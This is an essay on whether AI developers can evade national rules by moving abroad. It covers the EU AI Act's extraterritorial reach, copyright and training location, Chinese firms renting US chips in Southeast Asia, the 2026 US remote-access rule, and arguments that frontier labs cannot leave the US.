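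Countries have meanwhile written their own rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these rules cover much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else, including which models they apply to. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define a general-purpose model, only the European Union and South Korea base the definition on a property of the model itself and back it with a numerical threshold. Certifying countries against a common standard would be difficult while they disagree about what it should cover.

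### Where the proponents say the analogy breaks

*Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (Paech and Cohen, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, draws lessons for digital regulation from case studies of the financial crisis and of digital finance. After 2008, banking supervisors shared the goal of a stable financial system. Paech admits in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that digital regulators have no such shared goal. Governments disagree about how to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and technical talks can't settle that. Paech recommends cooperating where interests align, accepting differences elsewhere, and making access to each market conditional on following its rules.

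Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the Basel capital standards and is frank about where they don't fit. Just as a bank needs more capital for riskier assets, a company with a riskier model would need more testing, more outside audits and tighter limits on what the model can do. One of the measures of risk is

compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

where autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry.

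An auditor can check a bank's capital against its balance sheet, but nothing comparable exists for an AI company, so these scores would be estimates that the company has reason to push down. For example, a very capable model in a sealed test environment would have almost no reach and score close to zero, even though the company could connect it to the outside world the next day. Mehta proposes a minimum reach score for capable models to prevent this. Banks used conduits to exploit a similar weakness in the capital rules.

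Mehta lists other differences. No market continuously reprices an AI company's risk the way investors reprice a bank's debt. AI capabilities change within weeks or months, while credit booms take years. A central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but no institution can step in similarly once a dangerous model has spread. These differences make a common rule harder to agree on and enforce, and the last one makes failure more harmful, but they don't make AI companies less likely to move.

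Mehta still thinks common rules could work without every country, because a baseline agreed by the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would deter much of the arbitrage. The 1988 capital standard spread in roughly this way from London and New York. Marwala's proposal is less demanding. Countries would recognise one another's safety certificates, and developers would carry auditable records of how they trained and tested their models.

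### Why customers cannot move to Bermuda

The main reply to the argument is that a government does not need to control where a company works if it controls whether the company can sell. The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed this idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), a book on how EU rules come to govern companies elsewhere. It gives five conditions, which Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, summarises:

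- the market is large, so leaving it is expensive;
- the regulator has the skill and the power to enforce its rules;
- lawmakers want strict rules;
- the thing they regulate cannot easily move away;
- making separate versions for different markets costs more than following the strict rule everywhere.

AI products differ from the Eurodollar market on the fourth condition. A bank could book a deposit offshore and keep the depositor as a customer. A company that sells a chatbot to Germans can move its headquarters and data centres abroad, but its customers are still in Germany, so moving doesn't exempt it from a rule that applies to the sale.

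The fifth condition instead concerns whether people outside the market get the same protection. Josephson, who applied the theory to possible Californian rules, estimated only a 20% chance that a rule based on the amount of computing used in training would spread beyond the state, partly because a developer could split off a separate version late in training. So a company may follow a rule in one market and ignore it in another, which is fine if the rule protects local consumers but not if the danger comes from models sold elsewhere.

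The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the main test. Article 2 applies it to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. It also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. A recruitment firm in India that uses AI to rank job applicants for a German employer can therefore fall under the Act, even if its software never runs in Europe. Most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can deal with.

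Companies that dislike EU rules can still withhold their products. Lancieri and his co-authors report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. The AI Act was not the only cause, and not always the main one. When Apple held back its AI features in 2024, it blamed a European competition law, and it released them in the EU the following year. In 2023 OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy after the privacy regulator intervened. When companies withhold a product, Europeans go without it and the companies give up customers, but they still can't sell to Europeans under lighter rules.

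However, it may give companies influence over the content of the rules. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the Act, and Paech reports that by May 2026 EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone the toughest duties on high-risk systems, some until 2028. Systems already in use before the new deadlines will be exempt. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but it also presented the changes as a way to make Europe more competitive. The postponement is therefore weak evidence of a race to the bottom, and better evidence that a government with full power over a foreign company may still hesitate to use it.

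### The same training under two rules

Whether a company can avoid a copyright rule by working abroad depends on how the rule is written. British copyright law forbids copying that takes place in Britain. In 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train an image generator. Getty dropped this part of its case during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Stability had used rented computers in the United States.

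Getty continued with a claim that did not depend on where the model was trained. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work, and Getty argued that the trained model was one. In November 2025 the court rejected this argument because the model did not store copies of the photographs. The following month, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal that ruling. Nothing in the case shows that Stability trained the model on American computers to avoid British law, but training there had that effect.

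The AI Act instead requires a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for respecting owners who have opted out of having their work used. According to Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules. Under this rule, Stability could not defend itself by arguing that it trained its model in an American data centre.

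The European rule has limits. A recital guides how courts read a law but doesn't create a duty by itself. The Act requires companies to have a policy, and regulators enforce that requirement, but it doesn't give a photo agency a new right to sue over copying in the United States. Still, the rule removes much of the benefit of moving training elsewhere.

### What sales rules do not reach

A rule on sales does not bind a company that isn't selling in the market it covers. Bradford makes this point about human rights, arguing that the EU can keep out a product that breaks its rules much more easily than it can police people who never enter its market. Losing European customers would not deter Nussbaum's invented firm. Nor would a rule on sales stop someone abroad from attacking a European hospital's computers with a model that the EU has never allowed on its market.

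Models that a company uses only internally are another gap, and possibly a larger one. Developers often use their most capable models for research and other internal work before releasing them. The AI Act places some duties on companies while they develop a general-purpose model for sale, but Mehta finds that tools never meant for the market remain largely outside any formal regime. If such a model helped cause an accident or someone stole it, the EU would have had no sale to regulate beforehand.

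The country where a company is based has more direct power over it, and can use that power in ways that affect customers abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how a US licence requirement in mid-2026 restricted foreigners' access to a company's AI models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 1 July it restored international access to the more widely used model, with tighter safeguards, while the more specialised one remained limited mostly to approved American institutions.

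## Where AI companies rent compute and where they are based

By late 2026, the best-documented case of AI developers using foreign territory to avoid a rule was Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. The United States restricted the sale of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies but let them rent the same chips over the internet. Alibaba, ByteDance and others stayed in China and ran some of their most demanding work in data centres in Southeast Asia.

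### Renting the chips they could not buy

Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed an American licence to obtain advanced AI chips, wherever it wants to use them. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes official guidance from May 2026 that this requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would therefore need a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, even to install them in Malaysia.

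A Chinese company that could not buy export-controlled chips could still pay a Malaysian data centre that already owned them to run its work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company got much the same computing as it would have by buying the chips, but legally it was buying a service. The Eurodollar market worked similarly, since the dollars stayed in American banks while the business moved to London.

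*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, lists reported cases of Chinese companies using Nvidia chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tan describes such rentals as legal at the time, even from data centres in the United States.

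Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese firms rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the Nvidia H100 chip. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it. The upper figure is a very loose ceiling, based on King's estimate of all the computing power available for commercial rent worldwide, minus what the leading American AI developers use.

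Analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also reached a similar estimate, that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million, including rented computing. If both estimates are about right, Chinese companies rent roughly a third of the computing they use.

### How the United States responded

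In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to limit these rentals through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and taken limited steps against remote access. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

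Some members of Congress had already tried to change the underlying law through the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine exports to include remote access to computing. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026 the House had passed a revised bill. The bill would let the Bureau require licences for rentals and penalise companies that ignored the requirement, but it would not itself forbid any rental.

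*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented chips abroad. The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

In November the Commerce Department used its existing power over chips to issue an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An interim final rule has legal force while the public comments on it.

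The first part concerns data centres anywhere abroad. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, whoever makes the transfer, such as its owner or operator, needs a licence. Officials decide each application individually. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media.

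Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

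989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A B200 is more than twice as fast, so about 330 would reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 about 45 times. Tan had suggested examining only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, but the government chose a much lower threshold. Tan says 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one.

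Under the second part, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. This applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports on them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this reporting as a monthly duty. An American cloud company can therefore supply its own data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, but it still needs a licence under the first part to rent significant computing power from that centre to a Chinese company.

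Both parts took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published the rule. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. Some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals, so data centres may face disputes about deals they thought were lawful.

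The rule appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. Selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, and Tan notes that the Bureau has few other ways to control who rents them. If only rentals from foreign data centres were blocked, Chinese companies could rent from American ones instead, which is why the Remote Access Security Act would cover both.

### The costs of controlling rentals

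Tan's article appeared six months before the rule, but most of its objections apply to the rule. One is that China could retaliate. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, in response to American tariffs and to the extension of American export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries. The two governments then suspended the extension and the rare earth restrictions for a year. China still makes 93% of the world's supply of these magnets, which the American defence industry needs.

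Host countries would lose revenue, and some would resent the United States deciding whom data centres on their territory may serve. American cloud companies have committed more than $21 billion to AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity under contracts of five to seven years. The Bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on the supply of chips that their data centres depend on.

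Data centres could also switch to Chinese chips to avoid having to investigate their customers. For now this would be difficult, because Chinese manufacturers have few AI chips to spare for export. But restrictions give China more reason to expand production, and the United States would have less influence once foreign data centres had another supplier. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies may learn something from Chinese companies' use of American cloud services.

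In early December, it was too soon to know how much the rule would reduce Chinese rentals, which depends largely on how many licences officials grant. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), the research firm Rhodium Group expects the United States to take a position between enforcing its technology controls firmly and using them to bargain.

The case supports the premise that AI work is mobile, since Chinese companies trained advanced models outside the country where they were based. It is much weaker evidence that safety rules would drive developers abroad. These companies were avoiding a rival government's attempt to deny them chips, and they could not have gained access by testing their models more carefully or publishing more about them. A safety rule usually lets a company carry on if it complies, which may be a small burden compared with going without the best chips.

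The Commerce Department could act alone, whereas the Federal Reserve could not regulate Eurodollars without other central banks. The department can put conditions on chips before they leave American suppliers and keep control over them afterwards. It therefore did not need Malaysia's consent to make a rule for data centres there, though enforcing the rule will be easier if Malaysia helps. Few other governments have comparable power over the chip supply.

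### What attracts data centres

Whether AI havens are possible depends partly on how much a country can gain by offering lighter rules. In a World Bank trade model of 85 countries, published in July 2026, the cost of producing computing power differs by only 12–20%. This gives countries with cheap electricity a modest advantage, which problems with regulation, financing and trust can cancel. For example, a country that can produce computing for $88 when it costs $100 elsewhere loses its advantage if expensive loans, slow permits and customers' worries about security add $12.

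Banks moved Eurodollar business for much smaller differences in cost, but they could book a deposit in Nassau without building anything there. A data centre needs land, a power connection and years of investment, and its owner cannot easily move it if the government changes the rules. Investors may therefore prefer a country with strict but predictable rules to one with light rules that might not last.

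An AI developer that rents computing power can move more freely than the data centre's owner, because it can take its next training run to another provider. Its choice can depend on more than price and legality. Chinese companies could legally rent chips inside the United States, which had far more of them, yet they seem to have preferred Southeast Asia. Tan attributes this to a desire to stay away from American intelligence agencies. This inference rests on limited information about rentals inside the United States, but it fits the World Bank's emphasis on trust.

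### Could a leading developer leave the United States?

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American president could stop a leading AI company from moving abroad, and probably would. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, has in mind a company that wants to escape the government's power completely. Moving the headquarters would not be enough, because a company that still relied on American cloud providers would still be under American control. It would have to move its chips, staff, money and models as well. Redwood expects this to fail for several reasons:

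1. Taking chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them, and the president can tighten export controls by executive order.
2. An emergency powers law lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. This could stop the company from moving its money and models, and the president would not need a vote in Congress.
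3. The company could not leave secretly. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a leading developer would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees.
4. It could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere, but it would lose most of its computing power. The government could press chipmakers not to supply replacements, and any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to avoid the company.

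Redwood concludes that companies can no longer gain leverage against regulation by threatening to leave the country, a tactic it says they have tried before.

The argument works best against a sudden, complete departure. A company could instead build new data centres abroad and hire more staff there over several years. Redwood expects the government to resist this too, but has less evidence. It cites a Biden-era rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but the government has since rescinded that rule. The November 2026 rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A president who wanted to keep a company's weights in the country would now have to use other powers or create a new control.

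The emergency powers law is also open to challenge. A court ruling against President Trump's tariffs has limited what a president can do with it. Redwood replies that tariffs are taxes, while blocking a company's transactions is an outright restriction.

The president might also choose not to act, perhaps out of sympathy for a company trying to escape a safety law that Congress passed and the president opposed. Redwood responds that letting the company go would threaten American leadership in AI, which both parties want to protect. That seems plausible for a company with military customers and some of the world's best models, but it is a political prediction that no company has yet tested. Export controls also wouldn't stop a company from leaving California for Texas.

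In June 2026 the US government showed that it could act quickly against a single developer, Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic switched off its models for everyone because of a new licence requirement, and the government eased the restrictions within weeks. The requirement concerned who could use the models, not where the company was based, so it only indirectly supports Redwood's argument. But it gave a developer with many foreign customers a reason to want to be based in another country.

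Austria then proposed that the European Union host Anthropic. Europe could offer legal certainty, not lax rules. Anthropic already had to follow the EU's AI Act for the models it sold there, so moving to Europe would not have exempted it. The proposal differs from the race to the bottom that many writers on AI policy expect, because Austria was trying to attract a developer to a place with stricter AI legislation. It also shows that a government with otherwise light rules can make companies think about leaving by using its power unpredictably.

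### Threats to leave Europe and California

Developers have threatened to leave over regulation, or warned that others would, but in the best-known cases no company moved. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which lawmakers were still negotiating. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company opened offices in Europe, and in 2024 the EU passed the Act with duties for developers of general-purpose models.

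In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California safety bill for the most expensive AI models, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that moving would not help because it applied to any developer doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. The warnings may have influenced the veto, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign against the bill. A year later, Newsom signed a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

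A more direct threat to leave California concerned charity law. In 2025 the state's attorney general was examining OpenAI's plan to restructure the business that its non-profit controlled. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if the plan met too much resistance. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The attorney general allowed the restructuring in October and announced that the company had committed to stay in California, among other concessions.
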